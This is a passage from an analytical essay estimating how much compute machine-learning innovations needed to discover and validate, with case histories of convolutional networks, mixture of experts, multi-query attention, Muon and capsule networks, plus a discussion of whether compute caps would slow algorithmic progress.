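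DeepSeek had earlier run a much smaller controlled test. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Python code in four settings: with no documents rearranged, with half, with all, and with half treated by a rival method. The model trained with all documents rearranged was the best at filling gaps but the worst at ordinary code completion, so they chose to rearrange half. The full Python dataset was 121 gigabytes, or perhaps 35 billion tokens. If each model trained on all of it once, the four runs took about 1e21 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the original paper's total.

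Multi-token prediction allows a better comparison. Language models normally learn to predict only the next token, but this method trains them to predict several at once. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) reports about 500,000 hours of chip time on A100s and H100s for all the models in the paper. Barnett's figure of 3.9e23 FLOP is plausible for a mixture of the two chips, since it implies that they ran at 69 per cent of their peak if all were A100s and 21 per cent if all were H100s.

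DeepSeek's test took 1.7e23 operations. The company trained two small models (2.4 billion active parameters, 1.33 trillion tokens each) and two large ones (20.9 billion active parameters, 540 billion tokens each). One model in each pair also learned to predict one extra token. At six operations per active parameter per token, the four runs total 1.74e23 operations, which matches Barnett's entry.

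For a third idea, load balancing without an added loss term, the catalogue lists only the original paper, at 2.8e21 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model works badly if a few experts get most of the tokens, and the usual remedy, a penalty added to the loss, interferes with learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection according to its recent load. In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's excess over the average load fell from 72 to 4 per cent, and prediction improved slightly. DeepSeek then repeated the comparison with a pair of small models and a pair of large ones, much as it had for multi-token prediction. By the same rule, those four runs took 1.8e23 FLOP, about 66 times the original entry.

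The adopter's test thus used between one-sixtieth and 66 times the original paper's compute. DeepSeek's two big tests, however, were nearly the same size, and each used between 5 and 6 per cent of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek probably chose the test size to suit the model it was about to train, whichever idea it was testing. If so, the compute a laboratory uses for validation will grow with its flagship runs even if the ideas get no harder to verify.

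In both tests the large pair used nearly four-fifths of the compute and mostly confirmed what the small pair had shown. With multi-token prediction, the small models solved 26.8 per cent of the programming problems on the HumanEval benchmark, up from 20.7, and the large ones solved 53.7 per cent, up from 44.5. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the small model gained three points and the large one lost about one. DeepSeek could not have known how far the small results would hold without doing the large runs. Some of the small-scale work carried over unchanged. Wang and colleagues tuned the size of their nudge only on the smallest model, and DeepSeek-V3 used the same value for nearly all of its training.

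### Why the totals rose

Leaving out the negligible entries, Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76).

Cheaper chips account for some of this growth. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Dividing the 2.53-fold annual growth in compute by 1.3 gives 1.95, so spending per innovation roughly doubled each year. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, spending grew by more than 40 per cent a year.

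The rest of the growth could mean that good ideas had become harder to find, that researchers had begun to demand more proof, or that they had more money. DeepSeekMoE suggests that proof accounts for most of it. By the six-operations rule, one of its small runs took about 18 times as much compute as the big transformer of 2017, and cheaper chips alone would have allowed five or six times as much. The totals for the two papers differ by a factor of 3,000, so most of the growth was in compute used after the idea first looked good.

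Multi-token prediction is evidence that some innovations are harder to discover with small models. On programming problems, Gloeckle and colleagues found that the method made their smaller models worse and helped only larger ones. They think this "usefulness only at scale" is a likely reason why others had overlooked the idea, which they trace to work from 2020. Tiny models did benefit on artificial tasks. Those with up to 30 million parameters learned to complete repeated names in children's stories much better when they predicted two tokens at a time. But this advantage had vanished by 100 million parameters, so a researcher who tested increasingly large models might reasonably have given up.

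The choice of entries also steepens the trend. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6e22 FLOP, and five of the eight came from DeepSeek, whose reports on new models include large training runs. A line fitted to the 19 counted entries from before 2024 rises by a factor of only about 2.1 a year. The entries also vary widely, from 6.2e20 to 1.05e23 FLOP between March and August 2022 alone.

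Still, the figures help address whether good ideas need a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of frontier compute, which the three papers that Greenblatt relied on left open. Training compute at the frontier grew about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the compute in these papers. The published experiments grew, but as a share of a frontier run they shrank by about half each year. The figures cover only what researchers who publish chose to use, and the best-equipped laboratories publish little.

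### What a compute cap would have excluded

Barnett compiled the catalogue to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He considers limits on the operations a developer may use in a given period, such as 1e21 FLOP a month, and limits on the chips a developer may own. He then counts how many innovations would have fitted within these limits.

A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded about half of the 36 innovations in the catalogue. According to the catalogue, 18 used less than 1e21 FLOP, 24 less than 1e22 and 29 less than 1e23. With 1e21 FLOP a month, researchers could also have completed each of the six that used between 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP in two to six months.

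A limit of eight H100s gives a similar result. Nine of the 23 entries with a known capacity exceed it. Of the 13 entries with an unknown capacity, nine used more than 6e22 FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least seven months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If those nine are counted too, the limit excludes 18 of the 36 entries.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He adds that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might begin to matter.

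The counts show which successful experiments would have fitted under a cap, but a capped laboratory would have to fit its failures under the same limit. In the screening model those failures multiplied the compute per success by thousands, so a cap would have a larger effect than the catalogue suggests. On the other hand, Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones sooner and favour ideas that need less compute to develop. For DeepSeekMoE, they could have kept the small runs and dropped the four big ones, though they would not have learned whether the design worked at 140 billion parameters. We can't tell from the catalogue which effect is larger. It does make it hard to argue that a cap near GPT-2's level would have prevented most of these ideas from being tried at all.

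### Post-training

The catalogue leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text-predicting model into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems. Barnett left these methods to future work, and no one seems to have done a comparable audit of them since. When he wrote, post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining, so experiments on it may also have used less compute. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for instance, Zhu and colleagues used 6 trillion tokens for additional pretraining and 1 billion for fine-tuning on example answers. Barnett warned that this might change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones.

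An audit would need a different formula for such methods. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts fine-tuning on examples at the usual six operations per parameter per token. For reinforcement learning, it adds two operations for generating each token, two for checking the token against a reference copy of the model, and six for the update:

C = (2 + 2 + 6) · N · T = 10 · N · T

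where N is the number of parameters and T the number of generated tokens. Without a reference copy, the factor is 8. An experiment in which a model with 8 billion parameters generates a billion tokens would take 8e19 FLOP, twice the total for the transformer paper. The formula counts operations only, and writing text one token at a time can leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the experiment may need more hours on the hardware than a pretraining run with the same number of FLOP.

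## Case histories: which stage held each idea back

Barnett's totals show how much compute went into the paper that introduced an idea, but not how many years passed before a leading model used it or what caused the delay. The histories of convolutional networks, mixture of experts, multi-query attention, the Muon optimizer and capsule networks give some answers. The first four went from a first trial to a win over a strong baseline and then into leading models, but capsule networks did not. Most of the FLOP figures are again rough estimates from chip-hours or the six-operations rule.

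### Convolutional networks, 1989 to 2012

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, which takes far fewer parameters than a separate connection for every pixel. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes one with 9,760 parameters, trained on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes. It misread 5 per cent of the test digits. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. With about 65,000 connections and 23 passes over the data, it used roughly 7e10 FLOP, which an H100 can do in less than a millisecond.

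The later stages went fairly quickly for character recognition. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues reported in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that by 1998 a system built on the same design was reading several million bank cheques a day. Most researchers working with photographs kept using hand-designed features for another fourteen years.

In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described code for graphics chips (GPUs) that trained convolutional networks 10 to 60 times faster than a CPU. Their networks had the lowest published error on several standard sets of small images. Later that year the group won a traffic-sign recognition contest with 99.46 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the human volunteers who took the same test.

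Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) then trained the network now known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took about 5e17 FLOP, over five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the team's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would also have won. Within about two years nearly every serious entrant used convolutional networks.

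Compute explains much of the delay. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as many operations as training the 1989 network, and would have taken some 60,000 years at the speed of the 1989 run. The world's fastest supercomputer in 1997 sustained about 1e12 FLOP/s and could in principle have trained AlexNet in under a week, but its owners had built it to simulate nuclear weapons, and nobody yet had a million labelled photographs to train on. ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's images, dates from 2009.

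Missing ideas also contributed to the delay. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has recalled that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms. Had he been offered a computer ten times bigger, he said, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for". He changed his mind when the GPT-3 paper of 2020 showed that one design kept improving at many practical tasks simply by growing. This is one person's account, given in hindsight, and he may have tidied it up a little. But it fits an experiment he published in 2022. He retrained a copy of the 1989 network on a laptop in about 90 seconds, then added later techniques such as dropout and a better optimizer. The error rate fell by about 60 per cent on the same digits, and the network was no slower to use. The improved version did train for longer, and Karpathy knew which techniques to add, whereas researchers in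 1989 would have had to find them among many that don't work.

Validation on photographs held convolutional networks back. It needed fast chips and a large dataset, which became available within a few years of each other. Cireşan's results were already good evidence in 2011, so recognition took perhaps a year.

Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues more broadly from this history that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Convolutional networks were held back for two decades while computers were built around sequential processors, and succeeded when chips designed for video games turned out to suit them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats, and that a year later another team did much the same with two processor cores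 and four GPUs. If she is right, a count of operations can mislead, because the same number of operations may be practical on one kind of chip and impractical on another.

### Mixture of experts, 1991 to 2024

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks together with a gating network that sets how much weight each one gets. The networks learned to distinguish four vowels using measurements of recorded speech. The mixtures needed about half as many passes over the data as a single network trained in the usual way, and a run took fewer than a billion operations.

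This experiment ran every expert on every input, so it saved no compute per example and didn't test the feature that matters today, which is skipping most of the network. Proposals to do that came much later, and the earliest that *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* cites date from 2013. One of them stacked layers of experts but still ran them all, and mentioned the possibility of skipping some only in its conclusion. Counting from 1991 therefore makes the delay look about two decades longer than it was.

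The early attempts to skip experts brought no large gains, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* blames several practical obstacles. GPUs are efficient when they process many examples at once. If a layer has n experts and sends each example to k of them, a batch of b examples leaves each expert with only about

k·b / n

examples. With 1,024 examples and 4 of 256 experts active, that is 16 per expert, too few to keep a GPU busy. The team's solution was to pool the batches from all the chips in the cluster, so that with 16 chips each expert would get 256 examples.

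Another obstacle was communication, since examples have to be sent to whichever chip holds the chosen expert. A GPU can do thousands of operations in the time it takes to send one number, so the team gave the experts wide hidden layers, which do more arithmetic on each number received. The gating network also tended to pick the same few experts, which then trained faster and got picked even more. Without a penalty for uneven use, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 39.8. With a suitable penalty, perplexity was about 35.6. Finally, earlier studies had used at most 600,000 images, probably too few to justify a huge number of parameters.

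None of this was due to a shortage of compute. The largest of the team's three main runs on a billion-word news dataset took 47 hours on 32 K40 GPUs, or about 8e18 FLOP. The best earlier model had taken 59 hours on the same number of K40s, or about 7e18 FLOP. After ten passes over the data, the new model had a perplexity of 28.0 and the earlier one 34.7. The earlier model only reached 30.6 even after a hundred passes, which makes the result unusually good evidence for a first large test.

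Leading language models stayed dense for years, using all their parameters on every token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, attributed the slow adoption of mixture-of-experts models to complexity, communication costs and unstable training. Part of their solution was a simpler router that sends each token to only one expert. Shazeer and his co-authors had conjectured in 2017 that a router must send each token to at least two, because it could not learn without comparing them. In a test on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, the Switch Transformer reached a set quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 for the best of the two-expert versions and 131.1 for a dense model that did over three times as much computation per token. The Switch Transformer's run took around 8e19 FLOP.

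Fedus and colleagues also made it possible to train the sparse model in a 16-bit number format, which is faster but had caused training to fail. They kept only the router's calculations in 32 bits, with almost no loss of speed. They found gains with as few as two experts, in models that fit in the memory of ordinary GPUs, so an outsider could have done much of this work.

Some of the trouble appeared only in large models. The Switch model with the most parameters, 1.6 trillion, trained without instability. Another, with a quarter as many parameters but seven times as many operations per sequence, was sometimes unstable, even with the remedies that had worked on other models. It also predicted text better than the dense model it was matched with, but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (87.5 against 89.3). The comparison isn't quite fair, because it had been trained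 on only about half as much text. Still, a laboratory planning a flagship run in 2021 had reasons to hesitate over using a Switch model.

There was also less need to take the risk, because dense models kept improving as they grew. Fedus and colleagues say this success weakened the motivation to try sparse ones. Citing Hooker, they attribute the success partly to dense models and deep-learning hardware having adapted to each other. Google had trained GLaM, a sparse model with 1.2 trillion parameters, by the end of 2021. But Meta still used "a standard, dense Transformer" for its largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, and gave training stability as the reason (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

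By then the alternative, mixture of experts, was well established. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models with this design. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint and took 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. These figures exclude earlier research and small-scale tests, and the main parts of the design had already been tested in a full-sized model, DeepSeek-V2. Meta switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in 2025.

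Validation was the slow stage here. Researchers knew by 2017 that the idea worked, but they spent several more years making it stable and convenient in transformers large enough to matter. Compute was part of the reason, since the worst instabilities appeared only in large runs. The other reasons were the engineering work and a lack of urgency while the existing method still worked. Controlled experiments can show better than this history how the size of the gain depends on compute.

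### Multi-query attention: a proof that is partly arithmetic

A transformer writes text one token at a time, referring back to all the earlier tokens. Its attention heads are parallel units that each pick out different relations between tokens. For every earlier token, each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Each head then computes a query for the new token and compares it with the stored keys to decide which values to use. Multi-query attention keeps a separate query for each head but shares one set of keys and values across all heads.

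Nobody has to train a model to find out how much memory this saves. The store, or cache, takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads of width 128 and two bytes per number needs 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KB per token. With one shared key-value head it needs 16 KB. The chip has to read the whole cache again for each new token, along with the model's parameters, so a smaller cache also saves time. The table assumes a model of 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB, and an H100 that reads 3.35 TB per second.

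| Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache for eight texts of 8,192 tokens | Time to read cache and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 512 KB | 32 GB | 15 ms |
| 8 | 128 KB | 8 GB | 7 ms |
| 1 | 16 KB | 1 GB | 5 ms |

The middle row describes a real model. The smallest Llama 3 has 32 layers, 32 heads of width 128 and 8 key-value heads.

Shazeer made a more general version of this argument in 2019. If the text is n tokens long, the model's internal vectors have d numbers, and the chip works on b texts at once, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic during writing is proportional to

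n/d + 1/b

A ratio near 1 is bad, because chips can do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch numbers. Larger batches shrink the second term but leave the first alone. Sharing keys and values among h heads changes the ratio to

1/d + n/(d·h) + 1/b

so the troublesome term falls by a factor of h. In his test model h was 8, and writing sped up about twelvefold. The algebra gave the right direction and roughly the right size.

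Training is different, because the model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel and reuse the data it has fetched. A training step took 433 milliseconds with the old method and 425 with multi-query attention. An experiment that compares only training speed or loss will therefore show no benefit at any scale. Josephson's team called multi-query attention a clear case of an innovation that helps large models much more than small ones. Greenblatt replied that its benefit in large models was easy to predict from first principles, and he is plainly right about memory.

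Sharing keys and values makes the model less expressive, and the effect on quality can't be calculated from the formula, so Shazeer had to train models to measure it. With sharing, perplexity on the billion-word dataset rose from 29.9 to 30.2. He also tried saving memory by using fewer or narrower heads, but those versions did worse, at 30.9 to 31.2. Each run took about 1e19 FLOP, so getting a first answer on quality also took little compute.

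Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM used multi-query attention in April 2022, about two and a half years later, in a run of roughly 2.5e24 FLOP. By then the savings were enormous. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, calculated that with ordinary attention, a model of that size would need a cache of 3 TB for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each, three times the memory of its parameters. (The formula above gives the same answer for 118 layers and 48 heads of width 128.)

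Pope and colleagues also found that the memory saving depends on how the model is divided among chips. A model this big has to be spread over many chips, usually with different heads on different chips. If all the heads share one key and value, this layout puts a full copy of the cache on every chip and the saving disappears. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip different texts. On 64 chips with 128 texts at once, the longest possible text was 1,320 tokens with ordinary attention, 660 with multi-query attention in the usual layout, and 43,000 in the new one. The usual layout did worse than ordinary attention because PaLM's heads were also twice as wide as those in the ordinary-attention version. For the speed comparison, they used a version of PaLM with 8 layers instead of 118. This part of the validation therefore needed a lot of hardware but very few operations and no training.

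The same measurements may explain why adoption was slow. With short texts, other parts of the model take up nearly all the time, and in a benchmark with 60 tokens of input and 20 of output, the advantage of multi-query attention was too small to notice. In 2019 few organisations were serving large language models to many users, let alone with long documents, so the problem that multi-query attention solves was not yet expensive.

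Showing that quality held up took more compute each time. Ainslie and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that several T5 models (an earlier Google language model) trained from scratch with multi-query attention had frequent jumps in loss, and that training collapsed when the team fine-tuned them on long inputs. As a compromise, they proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one key and value. In the largest T5 model, ordinary attention averaged 47.2 across seven tasks and took 1.51 seconds per example. Multi-query attention scored 46.6 in 0.24 seconds, and a version with eight groups scored 47.1 in 0.28 seconds. The team got these results by converting an existing model. They say they lacked the compute to also train a grouped model of that size from scratch, so they could not tell whether conversion had reduced quality.

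Meta trained three models of 30 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, one with ordinary attention, one with multi-query attention and one with grouped attention (*Llama 2*, 2023). Each run took about 2.7e22 FLOP, 2,700 times as much as one of Shazeer's. Grouped attention did about as well as ordinary attention on most tasks and better than multi-query attention on average, so Meta chose it for the two larger Llama 2 models. Together, the three runs used about a tenth of the compute that went into the largest Llama 2 model.

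By 2025 grouped attention was common, and *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) left the original multi-query form out of its analysis because it lowers accuracy too much. But the multi-query idea is still used in DeepSeek's latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token and stores only that vector and a small extra key for word position. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 70 KB per token, compared with about 4 MB if each of its 128 heads stored separate keys and values. An appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows that such a model uses the multi-query form when it generates text, with all heads sharing one entry. Barnett estimates that the latent attention paper used 1.56e23 FLOP, about 80 times his estimate for grouped attention.

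Recognition was the slow stage for multi-query attention, and a shortage of compute for experiments was not the main reason. The first paper already contained the case for its speed, but demand for cheap text generation grew later. Large runs were still needed to settle the question of quality, and their results favoured a modified version.

### Muon, 2024 to 2026

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters in response to its errors in training. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan introduced in late 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It adjusts the change to the matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction, where normally a few directions would dominate. Doing this exactly would be slow, but a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly,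 give a good enough approximation.

Muon's first public successes came in speed contests. In one, participants race to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on one machine with eight H100s. The starting point was Karpathy's code, which took 45 minutes and about 7e18 FLOP. Other improvements had cut the record to 31 minutes by the summer, and Muon cut it to 25 in October. Jordan also used Muon to break a record for classifying small photographs, in a 2.6-second run on one A100 that used less than 1e15 FLOP.

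Contests like this are a way to get a well-tuned baseline with little compute. Jordan argued that papers on optimizers keep claiming to beat AdamW with results nobody can repeat, because the people running the comparison have little reason to tune AdamW well. In a contest, anyone who thinks AdamW could do better can try to set a new record with it. That doesn't guarantee a fair result, since fewer people may tune the old method once a new one is popular. Independent comparisons have since found smaller advantages than the early reports did. Jordan trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and listed whether Muon would work in much larger runs as an open question.

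In February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported that the original version of Muon lost its advantage in longer runs, as some parameters kept growing. The company's researchers added weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero, and scaled the updates to each matrix according to its shape. By their scaling-law fits, Muon then needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. They used it to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 1e23 FLOP.

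Another problem appeared at the next scale. While preparing its flagship, Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a model with 9 billion active parameters and saw some attention scores (the numbers that decide how strongly one token draws on another) climb past 1,000, a sign that training may soon fail. The company added a rule that scales down the query and key parameters of any attention head whose scores get too high. With this rule, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jump in loss. Moonshot released it in July 2025. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and its training run took about 3e24 FLOP, about 400,000 times as much as a run in the speed contest nine months earlier.

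Muon is still in use. Moonshot built its 2026 model Kimi K2.5 on top of K2, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, trained GLM-5 with Muon the same year.

No stage held Muon back for long. Anyone who could rent a single machine had enough compute to discover it, and similar ideas had been around since at least 2015 without catching on. Small experiments were enough to find the right idea but not to finish the method, because both of Moonshot's fixes addressed problems that appeared only in longer or larger runs. An optimizer is also easy to adopt because it doesn't change the finished model's design and runs well on existing chips. Moonshot could therefore try Muon in a series of models it wanted to train anyway. Mixture of experts, by contrast, changed the model's design and did not run well on the chips of its time.

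### Capsule networks, which became famous first

An ordinary unit in an image network outputs one number for how strongly a feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that also describes the feature's position, angle and size. Capsules for parts, such as a nose or a mouth, each predict where the whole face should be, and if the predictions match, the network detects a face. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on the idea for years and published a first paper on it in 2011. It became widely known through *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), which newspapers and technology magazines covered within weeks.

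The evidence in that paper was modest. On handwritten digits, the capsule network made 0.25 per cent errors, against 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network with over four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2 and 8.1 per cent. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks voting together got 10.6 per cent wrong, while the best convolutional networks of the time got less than 4 per cent wrong. Sabour and colleagues acknowledged this, comparing capsule research to the state of recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, about a decade before those became the leading method. A follow-up paper in 2018 cut the best published error on a set of photographed toys by 45 per cent. The images in all these tests were tiny, and capsules never made it into a leading model.

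In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Google engineers Barham and Isard blame machine learning tools for the difficulty they had running a newer version of capsules on larger images. The main libraries rely on a few operations that experts have tuned by hand for each chip, mostly multiplications of large matrices. Capsules need many small matrix multiplications in an unusual arrangement, so a program can use the tuned operations only by repeatedly copying and rearranging data, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Capsule code ran reasonably well on CPUs, but on GPUs and TPUs it was either slow or took an expert a long time to write. Hooker presents this as a current case of the hardware lottery. If she is right, capsules had a compute problem that FLOP counts don't measure, because every experiment took far longer than its number of operations implied.

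There is good evidence that the idea behind capsule networks was also weak. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested five procedures for combining the predictions of lower capsules. These often did worse than giving every connection equal or random strength. Combining predictions by agreement is central to the method, so these results are hard to attribute to slow hardware. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that many capsules in deeper networks stopped responding to any input, and that the hierarchy of parts and wholes the theory predicts did not appear.

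In Hooker's defense, the question may still be open, because researchers make fewer attempts to fix an idea that is hard to test.

Mixture of experts needed years of such repairs. But capsules already trailed badly on CIFAR-10, where the images are so small that even slow code is fast enough, so better tools would probably not have made them competitive. Capsules failed at validation, and poor hardware fit was at most part of the reason.

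### The five cases side by side

| Idea | First trial | First win over a strong baseline | First use in a leading model | Slowest stage | Was compute the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989, 7e10 FLOP | 1990s for characters, 2011 for photographs | 2012, 5e17 FLOP | Validation on photographs | Largely, together with a lack of labelled images |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 with all experts active, about 2013 for skipping some | 2017, 8e18 FLOP | 2021 (GLaM), widespread by 2024 | Validation in large transformers | Partly; engineering and the success of dense models also mattered |
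| Multi-query attention | 2019, 1e19 FLOP | 2019 for speed; the grouped form matched ordinary attention in 2023, 2.7e22 FLOP per run | 2022 (PaLM), 2.5e24 FLOP | Recognition | Mostly not; demand for cheap text generation came later |
| Muon | 2024, 7e18 FLOP or less | 2024, in a public contest | 2025 (Kimi K2), 3e24 FLOP | None was slow | No |
| Capsule networks | 2011 | 2017 to 2018, on tiny images only | Never | Validation, which failed | Partly at most |

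Compute for a first trial was not the obstacle in any of the five cases. But a handful of chosen cases can't reliably show how often each stage is the slow one. Four are here because they succeeded, and the fifth is remembered because its inventor was famous. An idea that nobody had enough compute to try would have left no paper to include.

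## Replaying known winners at small scale

Case histories can only cover the experiments that researchers chose to run. Researchers can also study how much compute an idea needs by putting a method that is now standard into a small model and checking whether it beats the baseline there. These replays let them control the baseline and the tuning but, like the case histories, mostly cover ideas that succeeded.

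### A small GPT-2 with later improvements added

Josephson's claim that the largest advances need a lot of compute rests partly on such an experiment. Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a scaled-down GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, then repeated the run with later methods added. They reported the results in *LLM-e Guess*, the first version of the paper by Sanderson and colleagues. Josephson gives the model's size as 165 million parameters.

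Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, rotary position embedding, which marks a word's position by rotating its vector, and FlashAttention together produced a gain of about 3.5. The paper's results table gives only 3.03 to 3.14, but it seems to contain an error. Foley and colleagues estimated operations by multiplying the number of steps by the share of the chip's peak speed in use, which measures speed rather than work. FlashAttention therefore came out with a gain of 0.71 to 0.81, even though it cut the training time from 330 minutes to 250. Multiplying the share by the training time shows that all six runs used the same number of operations to within 1 per cent, about 4.4e18 FLOP each. The gain is then the ratio of steps, which is 3.5 to 3.6 for the combination.

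These runs were only slightly larger than the base transformer's in 2017, so anyone with that much compute could have seen that the three methods helped. The paper's other conclusion, that the largest gains need scale, has much weaker support. Foley and colleagues classed four innovations as scale-dependent: the transformer, mixture of experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones. They could not test the transformer because their baseline was already one. They left out mixture of experts because their model was too small, and tested only a crude version of sparse attention, which roughly doubled the compute needed. Multi-query attention, the remaining one, had a gain of 0.91 halfway through training and never reached the baseline's final loss.

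Greenblatt objected that this was the wrong measure, because multi-query attention is meant to speed up text generation, which the experiment didn't time. In his view, the results confirm only that some methods help small models. He added that a gain that varies with scale may still be predictable from small runs, a possibility the paper didn't examine.

He is right on both points. A test at a single model size also can't show that any gain is independent of scale. In their revised paper, Sanderson and colleagues used two sizes, about 50 and 110 million parameters. The combination gained 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger. This fits poorly with their description of the methods as scale-independent, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

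### The transformer against its predecessor

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C).

Their old method was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network widely used for text before 2017. For the November 2026 version of the paper, they trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a curve to the best runs of each kind:

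LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

If the LSTM's loss at C equals the transformer's loss at C/f, then

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(0.026/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

A hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the transformer's advantage about 3.6 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues report an advantage of 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives about 77 times, somewhat more than the 20 to 50 times that Sanderson and colleagues took from the original translation results.

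Even the 29 may depend partly on extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 1e17 FLOP by the six-operations rule, but the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8e17 FLOP.

The 7.9 figure is more reliable, and it matters more for estimating how much compute discovery takes. At that loss the LSTM needs about 1e16 FLOP, which an H100 running at a third of its peak speed can do in half a minute, and the transformer needs about an eighth as much. Foley and colleagues had written that the transformer's advantages emerge only in much larger models. In this replay its advantage is already large in models thousands of times smaller than today's, as Greenblatt said it would be. An innovation's gain can depend strongly on scale and still be large enough to be obvious in a tiny experiment.

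The transformer in this comparison included later improvements. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" version with four components changed back to older forms, and it needed about 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. An early-style transformer would therefore have needed about one-sixth as much compute as the LSTM to reach the same loss.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. They took most of its settings from a respected 2017 study, which recommended dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training to stop a network from memorising its data. Removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving that improvement through scale would take about eight times the compute, which equals the transformer's entire measured advantage at small scale. Dropout had made sense for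 the small datasets of 2017, where memorising was a danger. A team that copied the published settings without checking them would still have found the right winner but would have greatly overestimated its lead.

### Do small gains multiply?

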